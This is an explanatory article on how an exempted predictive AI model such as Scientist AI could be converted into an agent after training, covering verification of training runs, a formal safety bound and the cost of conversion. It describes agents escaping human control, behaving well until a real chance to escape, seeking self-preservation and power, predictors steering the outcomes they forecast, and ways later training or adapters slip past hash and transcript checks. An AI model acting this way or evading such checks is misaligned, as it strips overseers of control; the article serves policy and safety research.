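# Converting an exempted predictive AI model into an agent after training

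## Predictors, agents and how an exemption can be undone

A predictive AI model, or predictor, is trained only to estimate what is true or what observers will see. Its training does not reward it for the effects of its answers. An AI agent chooses actions, often over many steps, to bring about an outcome. Some researchers think the most serious risks from advanced AI come from agents, and they have proposed legal limits on building them. Such limits raise the question of whether to exempt predictors. An exemption would permit training or running a model that the rules would otherwise forbid, on the ground that the model does not pursue any goals.

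Suppose a regulator grants an exemption to a company training a very large predictor. Inspectors review the code and data during training, and the regulator certifies that the company did not reward the model for real-world effects. A month later, an engineer takes a copy of the model and trains it on a few thousand tasks, such as negotiating contracts or breaking into test networks, rewarding each success. The certificate still accurately describes how the company trained the original, but it no longer describes the engineer's copy, which is now an agent with much of the predictor's knowledge of the world. Conversion here means any later training that turns a predictor, or what it knows, into an agent.

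### How training makes a model and remakes it

The engineer took the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training run, in which the model absorbs most of its knowledge from a huge amount of data. Post-training is any training after that. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes the pretraining of current models as learning to imitate what humans write, and their later training as trial and error.

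Fine-tuning continues the training of existing weights on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to legal questions. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no such examples. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use RL to improve reasoning on problems with checkable answers, to make replies more pleasing to human raters, and for what Bengio calls agentic training, in which the model learns to complete tasks with software tools or by dealing with people. Agentic training bears most directly on an exemption because it trains a model to select actions for their effects, and on Bengio's account the finished system keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming.

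Neither kind of training has to alter the original weights. A developer can train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour, so a converted model may consist of the unchanged predictor and one small extra file. Distillation does not require access to the original weights, because the developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

This computation is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give two examples of scale in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, perform 10²² FLOP in roughly a week of training. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or three hundred times as much.

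### Scientist AI, a design for a predictor

Scientist AI is the candidate for exemption that researchers have worked out in most detail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it, and LawZero, a research organisation where Bengio works, is developing it. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might assign a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model also computes probabilities, but they are for which word comes next in a text rather than whether the text is true.

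Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. One, which LawZero calls contextualization, is a reworking of the training data. Measurements, proofs and the results of executed code enter the dataset as facts, while nearly everything else enters as a record that somebody said it. For example, the Predictor can safely learn that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, because he did write it, even though his claim is false. The Predictor then has to infer whether the claim itself is true, which should make it less likely to imitate the people who make such claims, along with their aims.

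The other feature is consequence-invariance, the requirement that no training signal depend on the downstream effects of the model's outputs. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and also forecasts the result. The player can forecast a defeat and then throw the match. A model rewarded for forecasts that come true after release would have the same incentive to influence the outcome. The design avoids this by scoring the Predictor only against a fixed dataset. The Predictor may still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, but nothing in training favours one consequence over another.

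The system has two parts besides the Predictor, an Explainer and a scaffold. The Explainer proposes explanations made up of intermediate statements that bear on a question. The Predictor assigns probabilities to those statements, and the system averages over several explanations to refine its estimate. The scaffold is ordinary program code that handles the system's interactions with the outside world and uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm with and without the release. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, state the rule in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event happens and the probability that it does not. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, the scaffold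 withholds it.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a given procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, an assumption not in LawZero's example, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42 and raise the log-odds by about 3.7. The scaffold returns no prediction. The location of this check matters for an exemption because the check is part of the deployment code, and someone who has only the weights can leave it out.

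Parts of the Scientist AI design are still unfinished. The 2026 paper proves, under stated assumptions, a bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor, but it gives only a list of requirements for contextualization, not a finished algorithm. It also treats deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor as out of scope.

### Three pillars of agency

In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and act on that preference, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. They argue that removing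 any one of the three substantially reduces the risk. Without affordances, even a highly intelligent system with strong goals cannot affect the world, and a system that has no goals has no reason to use its affordances in any particular direction. Scientist AI is an attempt to increase intelligence while keeping the other two low.

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that such a system is preferable to an agent. In their view, nobody can write down a goal precisely enough to exclude every harmful way of reaching it, and almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gain power, since both would help it reach that goal. Because the probability of disaster is unknown and the harm could extend to human extinction, they invoke the precautionary principle. They also think society would give up less than it might fear, because a Scientist AI could still speed up scientific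 research, check the actions that agents propose, and help researchers study how to build smarter systems safely. They expect it to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, whereas they read the evidence on current systems as suggesting that deception increases with scale.

If that expectation is right, capping a predictor's computation does little good as long as the predictor stays as its developers trained it, and the cap holds back a good deal of science. This is a strong argument for an exemption, but it holds only if the predictor stays unchanged. A very large training run supplies the intelligence, and an exempted developer can do that run without the cap. Someone who later converts the model into an agent only has to add goals and affordances.

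### Where an exemption could arise

One route to an exemption is in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours halting work towards superintelligence. The draft bans training runs above a set amount of computation and requires approval for medium-sized ones. Article IV lets a technical body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general deems safe. A carve-out can permit a run above the limit, under supervision, or create a presumption that a medium-sized run will be approved. Each member of the treaty's executive council, at first the United States and China, could veto a carve-out.

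The clause does not name predictors, so a predictor would have to qualify as an "other activity". The clause exempts an activity, in this case a training run, and sets no conditions on what anyone may later do with the resulting weights. The draft does address later training by counting fine-tuning and RL as training runs and setting a separate, lower limit for them. But small runs need no approval, and whether a conversion would fit within that allowance depends on how much computation it needs.

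The other opening comes from a proposal to regulate agents themselves. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article whose co-authors include Bengio and Stuart Russell, addresses AI systems that nobody can safely test. It focuses on long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to prefer the plans they expect to best serve a given goal over a long period. Michael Cohen explained the testing problem on the Center for AI Policy Podcast in 2024. A valid test of whether such an agent would escape human control has to give it a real chance to escape, and an agent capable enough to recognise a fake chance will behave well until a real one comes. Cohen concludes that the law should forbid such agents above some level of capability until researchers know how to make them safe. Regulators would list dangerous capabilities and estimate the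 resources and kind of training needed to produce them, with FLOP as one crude proxy.

In the same interview, Cohen offered to "give a pass" to systems that purely imitate humans. Cohen argued that however good an imitator becomes, its output advances a goal about as competently as the person it copies would. The Scientist AI design would not justify such a broad exemption, because Bengio and colleagues regard imitating human text as a source of unintended goals. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether an ordinary pretrained language model counts as a predictor.

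Cohen also acknowledged a way the exemption could fail. To imitate people very well, a model may need abilities beyond any person's, which it doesn't use when imitating them. Retraining the model for another objective might lead it to use those abilities. Cohen called this plausible but was unsure how easy it would be. On this view, a pretrained model is harmless in what it does but could be used to build the agents that the law forbids.

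As of December 2026 no government appears to have put such an exemption into force, so both the regime and its regulator are hypothetical. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

### Routes of conversion

Someone who wants to turn an exempted predictor into an agent can train in three ways, separately or in combination:

- Supervised fine-tuning. The trainer collects records of agents at work, each with a goal, a series of actions and their results, and trains the weights to produce the next action. For a Scientist AI Predictor this would also mean changing the form of the output, from a probability to an action.
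- Reinforcement learning on the weights. The trainer connects the model to tools or to a simulated environment and rewards it for completing tasks. The reward depends on what the outputs bring about, so this breaks consequence-invariance directly.
- Distillation. The trainer puts many questions to the predictor, for instance how likely each of several actions is to succeed, and trains a separate model on the answers. The predictor's own weights never change.

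An adapter can store the result of either fine-tuning or RL. Fornasiere and colleagues take it as given that a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor but "can easily be given goal-directedness" by instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of followed instructions) or by RL. They don't quantify "easily", and they are writing about models that already produce text. A Predictor that only scores statements is further from being an agent, and nobody can measure that distance for a full-sized Predictor until someone builds one.

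Fornasiere and colleagues also name placing a model in a software scaffold as a way to give it goals. This is a different problem because it involves no training. A short program can list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate the probability that each would achieve a chosen goal, carry out the action with the highest probability, and repeat. The loop as a whole is an agent, even though the predictor's weights are the same ones the regulator certified. The program can be even simpler with a language model, because when the model is given a text that sets out a goal, it continues the text as a person pursuing that goal might.

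The designers of Scientist AI accept such combinations and in some cases want them. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes a step, such as deploying a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms beforehand. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees concern goals arising inside the Predictor and do not rule out its use within an agent, and they leave the safety of agentic scaffolds outside the paper's scope. A rule about later training would not cover such combinations. A regulator who wants to prevent harmful wrapping has to control who may query the predictor, what they may ask and what software they may attach to it. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that access to a Scientist AI will need to be restricted and regulated. Wrapping can also lead back to conversion, because a wrapped predictor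 leaves a log of goals, actions and results that can be used directly to train an agent.

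## What verification at training time proves, and what later training removes

A regulator can certify three separate facts about a predictor. The first is its training history, meaning which data the developer used, in what order, with what objective and with how much computation. The second is its identity, meaning that a particular file of weights came from that training run. The third is its behaviour, meaning how the model answered when inspectors tested it.

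The training history remains accurate for the original weights, but it doesn't cover any later training of a copy. Inspectors can check whether a file contains the original weights by using a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned copy no longer matches. But the hash still matches if an engineer leaves the file alone and adds an adapter, or trains a separate model on the predictor's answers. Test results apply only to the weights that were tested, so inspectors have to test again after further training.

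Bengio and colleagues say that consequence-invariance is difficult to certify from a model's outputs alone, so for a design like Scientist AI, a regulator has to establish above all how the developer trained the model.

### How a developer can prove how it trained a model

The obvious check is to repeat the whole run and compare the results. That would cost as much as the original, and the weights would not match exactly anyway, because small hardware differences make two runs of the same program drift apart. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a cheaper scheme that combines records kept by the developer with records kept by the chips. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then built and tested methods for checking the developer's records. Together the two papers describe a procedure along these lines:

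1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of the entire dataset and derives a random seed from it. The seed fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data. Altering one data point would change the seed, so the developer cannot easily start from the finished weights and invent a false dataset to fit them.
2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. These checkpoints, with the data, code and settings, form the training transcript.
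3. At random moments, built-in software on each chip takes a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and logs a hash of it. Inspectors later examine a sample of chips and ask the developer for a transcript that accounts for each hash.
4. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment between checkpoints, repeats the training for a few segments, and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones.
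5. A hash of the final checkpoint ties the verified history to one file, which inspectors can also use later to track copies.

The low-compute tests rely on an effect that Choi and colleagues discovered. A language model briefly overfits to the data it has just seen, so right after a training segment it predicts that segment's text unusually well. A verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly produced it, using 1% of that data. The researchers tried this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and on published models of up to a billion parameters. The tests detected transcripts spliced together from two runs, checkpoints fabricated by interpolation, and false claims to have trained on data that the developer had skipped. Excluding the repeated segments, the checks used about 1.3% as much computation as the original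 training.

Secret extra data is harder to find and, for an exemption, more worrying. The memorization test cannot detect it, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. In the experiments, extra data in a single segment produced an unusually large change in the weights, and repeating the segment confirmed the discrepancy, even when the addition was only 5% and came from a different source. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition confined to a few segments would go undetected, as would small edits made directly to the weights. Their method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it goes and the developer cannot commit to the data in advance. This limitation matters less for an exempted predictor, because a Scientist AI run uses a fixed dataset, and a run whose developer cannot commit to the dataset beforehand does not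 qualify for the exemption.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer system that records every training step. Each update adds a signed entry to a log that the trainer can extend but not rewrite. The entry contains a hash of the data and a compact sketch of the weights before and after the update. The system replays a random sample of updates, about 1% in the experiments, and requires the final weights to match the log. The paper proves that an honest run always passes and puts an upper limit on the probability that a dishonest one does. With replay alone, the chance of missing all *k* false steps is 0.99 to the power *k*, or about 90% for ten steps and 5% for three hundred. Replay is therefore likely to catch a long stretch of undeclared training but not a handful of steps.

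Liu and Sharma trained models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and their method added at most 19% to the time per step in their main tests. They also tried to change an honestly trained model's behaviour without disturbing the sketch, and the check caught every altered version they report. However, a large model is around a hundred times the size of the largest one they trained, and the fast version of the method assumes that the trainer cannot forge or tamper with a disguised signing program running on the trainer's own machines.

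Zero-knowledge proofs could remove some of that trust. They let a developer prove that a computation followed the stated procedure without revealing the data or the weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about both. An auditor might ask whether any training record contains a reward. Such proofs of training are still at an early stage. Liu and Sharma consider them usually too slow for practical use, and cite one method that takes just under a second per update for a model of only ten million parameters.

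All of these methods verify a run that the developer has declared, but none shows that nobody trained the weights afterwards. Shavit says the chip-monitoring scheme does not cover small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of large models. The reason is that smaller runs take far more inspections to catch. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days, among 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year. For a run the size of GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, they would need to examine 24,300. For a run of 10²² FLOP, the week of work on sixteen chips described earlier, Shavit's formula gives about 760,000, which means examining every chip seven or eight times a year.

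### From a verified history to a claim about safety

Even perfect verification of how a model was trained does not establish that the model is safe. For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues connect training to safety with their Theorem 5.26, which puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

In the theorem, a Predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail raises the log-odds of a harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with always declining to answer. The designers name the event, such as the system escaping human oversight. The theorem also uses the training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the Bayesian posterior. The posterior is the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the fixed dataset and neutral starting assumptions. Sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands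 by loss groups those that are about equally far from the posterior.

Two quantities then determine the bound:

- R_shell describes Predictors before training, when their weights are random. Some fraction of the Predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions.
- C_bad describes what training does. It is a cap on how many times larger the dangerous fraction of any band can become, at any step of training.

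The theorem states that, at every step,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof uses the fact that the model lies in one of the bands at any given step. Within that band, the probability that it is dangerous is at most C_bad times the fraction that was dangerous before training, and that fraction is at most R_shell. The same limit applies in every band, so the average over the bands cannot exceed it. For example, with invented values of one in a billion for R_shell and 100 for C_bad, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in ten million.

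The hard part is showing that the two factors are small. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors, which random Predictors almost never make. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares this to winning a game of Go with random moves. If one move in a hundred is good enough and the game takes a hundred such moves, the chance of winning is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The paper's own example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

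The independence assumption is weak, and the paper presents the figure only as an illustration. A neural network that wrongly treats a certain kind of advice as harmless will make the same error thousands of times, so a single fault could produce most of the coordination. An appendix raises a similar possibility, that dangerous Predictors could stop being rare if the harmful errors lie along directions in which a Predictor can vary widely without leaving its loss band.

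The argument about C_bad is that the loss gives training no basis for favouring dangerous Predictors. Training pushes the model towards lower loss, and within a band all Predictors have nearly the same loss. Training would favour the dangerous ones only if something else that influences it, such as the slope or curvature of the loss, happened to be correlated with danger. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for this by checking whether such quantities predict dangerous behaviour among Predictors with equal loss.

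The safety case as a whole rests on these premises:

- The harm requires many coordinated errors, or very large ones. A disaster that could follow from one ordinary mistake is outside the argument.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare in every loss band before training.
- Training doesn't greatly increase their share of any band. Consequence-invariance is the main reason to expect this.
- Nobody has engineered the dataset or the starting assumptions to steer the posterior towards harm.
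- The ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail. Many releases that each look acceptable could still add up to a large risk, so the designers have to check this separately.

Even if every premise holds, the guarantee covers only misalignment that arises in the Predictor itself. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, agentic scaffolds, errors caused by too little data or computation, hostile queries designed to mislead the model, or interactions among several Predictors. Bengio and colleagues say that neither R_shell nor C_bad is directly computable in practice. Testers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in a narrow loss band, but finding none would not confirm it. A regulator therefore can't state a probability in the certificate, but inspectors can check whether the developer followed the training rules on which the argument depends.

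### Why reinforcement learning breaks the argument

The proof uses only the cap, C_bad, and not consequence-invariance, which is the reason for thinking that the cap is low. Consequence-invariance is a requirement on the training objective, the rule for updating the weights and the rule for choosing which checkpoint to keep. None of them may favour a Predictor because of what its released answers have caused, are expected to cause or ought to cause. For example, training may penalize a Predictor for misjudging the chance of a bank run, but not for causing one.

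In the talk, Bengio divides this into two conditions. During training, the model must have no two-way interaction with the world, so a developer cannot release forecasts and then train on the errors. Training must also not reward the model for effects it merely anticipates. Otherwise, a model that understands its own influence could learn to bias its answers to make later events easier to predict. A record of the data would not expose this second problem, because it can arise without any input from outside.

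Bengio and colleagues describe one safeguard called a stop-gradient, an instruction that blocks the training signal from passing a certain point. Inspectors would have to look for it in the code. The Predictor learns explanations of past data and uses them to predict the future, and the stop-gradient keeps errors about the future from changing those explanations. The researchers have not yet determined whether this is enough to meet their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

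That definition is a symmetry requirement. If the starting assumptions give two futures the same probability and someone swaps their labels throughout, training must treat the relabelled Predictor exactly as it treats the original. In the paper's example, a counter moves up or down one step at a time, and each published forecast influences the odds of the next move. A Predictor with this symmetry cannot draw the counter towards +10 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −10. The symmetry still permits steering that holds the counter at zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

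In the earlier example, the engineer rewards a copy of the model for each successful break-in. If two versions of the model are equally accurate, reinforcement learning shifts the weights towards the one whose outputs lead to more break-ins. The training signal now depends on the consequences of the outputs, which consequence-invariance was meant to prevent, so the reason for expecting a small C_bad no longer holds.

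With the invented numbers, if R_shell is still one in a billion but training multiplies the dangerous fraction by a billion, the bound becomes 1, which rules nothing out because every probability is at most 1. Thirty doublings are enough to produce a billionfold increase. A bound of 1 does not prove that the converted model is dangerous. A reward unrelated to the harm in question might barely change the dangerous fraction, but that would need a separate argument because the theorem no longer provides one.

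Some evidence suggests that training a Predictor to be an agent would change its character. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues that reinforcement learning strengthens the goal-directedness that language models pick up from human text. It cites a 2024 paper by Margaret Li and colleagues that describes a trade-off in which such training moves a model away from predicting the full range of human text and towards acting as a coherent agent. This evidence concerns ordinary language models, so it is only suggestive for a Predictor trained on contextualized data.

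The source of the reward matters more than the name of the algorithm. Bengio and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning whose reward gives the model a preference about future states of the world. Rewarding agreement with a fixed answer key, without releasing any answers, need not create such a preference. Supervised fine-tuning can break the argument even without an explicit reward. A trainer who collects a thousand records of agents at work and keeps only the successful ones has selected for outcomes. Training on those records also teaches the model to imitate the agents, so its target is no longer the posterior.

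A further round of honest training would not restore the bound, because C_bad has to cover every stage of the run, including the one that rewarded outcomes. The paper has a weaker result that does not use C_bad. If the ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail, a Predictor that converges on it becomes safe too. But this holds only in the limit of unlimited computation, and a converted model that has had some corrective training may be far from that limit.

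### Which updates keep the argument alive

A useful predictor will need updates, if only to learn about recent events. Bengio and colleagues' rules allow several kinds of update. The table shows how the rules apply to changes a developer might want to make.

| Later change | Does the argument survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new run on a larger fixed dataset, including records of what followed earlier answers | Yes | The outcomes are evidence about the world, and training does not reward the model for causing them |
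| Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on the fixed dataset | Yes | The choice does not depend on the effects of deployment |
| Supplying new documents or tool results with a question | Yes, after contextualization | The weights stay the same |
| Loosening the guardrail | Only after a new check | The definition of a dangerous Predictor includes the guardrail |
| Choosing a checkpoint by its errors after deployment | No | The choice favours a model that makes events easier to predict |
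| Feeding the results of released answers back into the same run | No | The model's answers now influence its own training |
| Reinforcement learning on agent tasks | No | The reward depends on what the outputs bring about |
| Fine-tuning on records of successful agents | No | The trainer has selected for outcomes, and the model learns to imitate |

The first and fifth rows can involve the same facts. Suppose a Predictor forecasts a poor harvest, farmers plant more in response, and the harvest turns out well. The developer can add the forecast, the planting and the harvest to the next run's dataset to help the new model learn how farmers respond to forecasts, but is not allowed to compare several checkpoints in use and keep the one whose harvest forecasts came true, since a forecast can come true because people acted on it.

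The new run should also start from fresh random weights. The theorem's baseline is the set of Predictors that exist before training, so a developer who continues from old weights would need to extend the argument to cover the earlier training. For a similar reason, the design does not start from a pretrained language model. Proof of training is directly useful here because the seed in the scheme by Choi and colleagues lets a verifier confirm that the initial weights were random.

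Proof of training helps less when a developer chooses among several finished runs. A company could train a new Predictor every month, each on a fixed dataset and with an honest transcript, and keep only the versions whose customers made the most money. Every certificate would be accurate, yet the company would be selecting Predictors for their consequences, which Bengio and colleagues rule out. The scheme by Choi and colleagues even lets a developer repeat a run with different seeds, for legitimate experiments. To detect this selection, inspectors would need records of the discarded models and the reasons for discarding them, which are not in the transcripts of the models the company kept.

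## Estimating what conversion by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning costs

An exemption that ends on conversion still offers some protection if conversion is slow and expensive, because inspectors have time to notice an actor who needs a year and a large data centre. If an actor needs only two weeks and sixteen rented chips, inspectors don't have that time, and the exemption depends almost entirely on who can get the weights. Conversion time is the time an actor with given chips and skill needs to turn a predictor into a working agent. For a predictor of human text, the published evidence suggests days or weeks for a modest agent, and far longer for one that competes with the best. For a Predictor of the Scientist AI kind, estimates have to rely on analogy.

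### How much of an agent a text predictor already holds

People wrote much of the text in a language model's training data while trying to get something done. An engineer's messages during an outage, a lawyer's letters in a dispute and the comments on a software change all record a goal, the steps someone took towards it and what happened next. To predict such records well, a model has to learn which steps tend to work. Whoever converts the model into an agent has to make it reliably produce goal-directed continuations, in a form that software can carry out, rather than the many others that human text allows. They do not need to teach it what a password is, or that a failing test calls for a change to the code.

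Part of the gap between base models and post-trained models is only a matter of format. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested four small base models, which are language models that have only been pretrained, on seven tests ranging from school mathematics to tool use. Without further training, the models averaged 7.5% when asked directly and 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. The developers' fully post-trained versions averaged 51.1%, so the better prompt closed about a quarter of the gap. One base model scored 8.5% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing gives 25%, which reflects its failure to follow the answer format more than its knowledge of science.

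### Reinforcement learning as conditioning on success

A trainer who uses reinforcement learning on a language model often rewards success and also charges a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's outputs, and it is zero only when the two models agree. A coefficient β sets its weight, and the trainer tries to maximize

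average reward − β × KL(new, old).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the model that does best by this measure. Write r(x) for the reward of an output x, and define a target model by

target(x) = old(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x) = β log(target(x)/old(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the trainer's objective cancels the old model and leaves

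β log Z − β × KL(new, target).

The first term does not depend on the new model. The second is never positive and is zero only when the new model equals the target. So at the optimum, the new probability of each output is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose a predictor completes a task in 2% of its attempts, success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1. The probability of each successful attempt is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling. Successes then have a total weight of 0.02 × 22,026, or about 440, against 0.98 for failures, so the success rate rises to about 99.8%. The KL divergence between the new model and the old is only about 5.6 bits, roughly the information needed to pick one item out of fifty. With a heavier penalty of β = 0.25, the success rate would rise only to about 53%.

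The formula does not change the relative probabilities of any two successful outputs. The trained model therefore behaves like the old predictor when it is predicting what a successful attempt looks like. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the pretrained model as a starting belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole sequences of states, which is the case that matters for an agent. The match is less exact in a real environment, because training can change the model's actions but not chance events in the environment.

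A converter can use a small penalty or none at all. Korbak and colleagues show that without a penalty, the model that maximizes reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, and its text loses variety and fluency. This is a nuisance in a chatbot but may not bother someone who only wants the task done. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek report using a coefficient of 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. In theory, so small a penalty would let training raise the probability of a success from almost any starting value to near certainty, but in practice the model must first produce that success during training.

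### Why long tasks are expensive to learn

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. It then completes a ten-step task in about 35% of attempts and a hundred-step task in 0.9¹⁰⁰ of them, or about one in 37,600. If each attempt at the hundred-step task uses 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), one success takes about 376 million tokens on average.

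The training algorithm makes this worse. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, samples 16 attempts at each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If all 16 fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from them. About 28% of groups contain at least one success when the success rate is 2%, but only about one group in 2,350 does when the rate is one in 37,600.

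Trainers can reduce the problem by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. If that raises reliability from 90% to 99% per step, the model will complete the hundred-step task in more than one in three attempts, up from one in 37,600. Trainers can also begin with short tasks or give partial credit for intermediate results. All of these help, but someone has to supply the demonstrations, and partial credit can reward the wrong behavior.

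Even a plain pass-or-fail reward is hard to get right. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined a public collection of software tasks in which hidden tests decide the reward. In a sample of tasks that the researchers' 9-billion-parameter model failed to solve in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected correct solutions. One task asked for a warning message without giving its wording, and the test accepted only the original developers' exact sentence. Training on the uncorrected tasks improved the model by 3 points on one held-out test and not at all on another. Training on an equal number of audited tasks improved it by 5.4 and 2.4 points. A converter who wants an agent for breaking into networks or running a business would also need to build tasks and checks for those fields, and may find fewer to download.

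### What published conversions show

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a well-documented case of reinforcement learning applied directly to a large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The researchers gave the model no demonstrations and rewarded it when a simple program found its answer correct and in the right format. Over 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each (about 5.3 million attempts), its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The final DeepSeek-R1 model had further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that R1 cost $294,000 to train and that the company used 512 Nvidia H800 chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes the $294,000 to the reinforcement-learning stage and compares it with $5.576 million for the base model, a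 figure that excludes earlier research and trial runs. On those figures, the later training cost about a nineteenth as much as the original.

This training turned the model into a reasoner, not an agent. The model succeeded about one time in six at the start, so it received rewards often, and programs checked most of its answers against a fixed key. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, R1 had yet to improve markedly on some tasks in fields such as software engineering. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can greatly change what a large predictor does for a small fraction of its original cost, at least where answers are easy to check.

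Tool use is closer to agency. In *PostTrainBench*, the trainers were themselves AI agents. Each had ten hours on one H100 chip, which costs up to about $30 to rent, to improve a base model of up to 4 billion parameters on one test. In the function-calling test, the model receives a request and a description of a tool and has to write a correct call with exact values. Base models scored 1.5%, and giving them worked examples barely helped. After training by Claude Opus 4.6, they averaged 75.9%. By November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reported an average of 94.4% for models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol under the same limits, compared with 85.0% for the developers' own versions. But a single tool call is only one component of an agent, and ten hours on one chip is enough to train a narrow skill, not general competence. Across all seven tests, the best system in *TrainExplorer* reached only 39.0%,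 compared with 51.1% for the developers' versions.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI agents larger budgets: six days, up to 1,000 chip-hours and $300 each for their own use of AI models. Each agent started from the base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion (its active parameters) for each token. The base model could not end an answer, because Nvidia had never trained the token that marks the end of a turn. All ten agents produced working assistants, and the best closed a median of 76% of the gap to Nvidia's own instruction-tuned version across twelve tests. One agent stopped after 19 chip-hours, and people still rated its model above two that had used about 1,000. Six of the ten agents trained only adapters. The resulting assistants answer questions, so they too are not agents.

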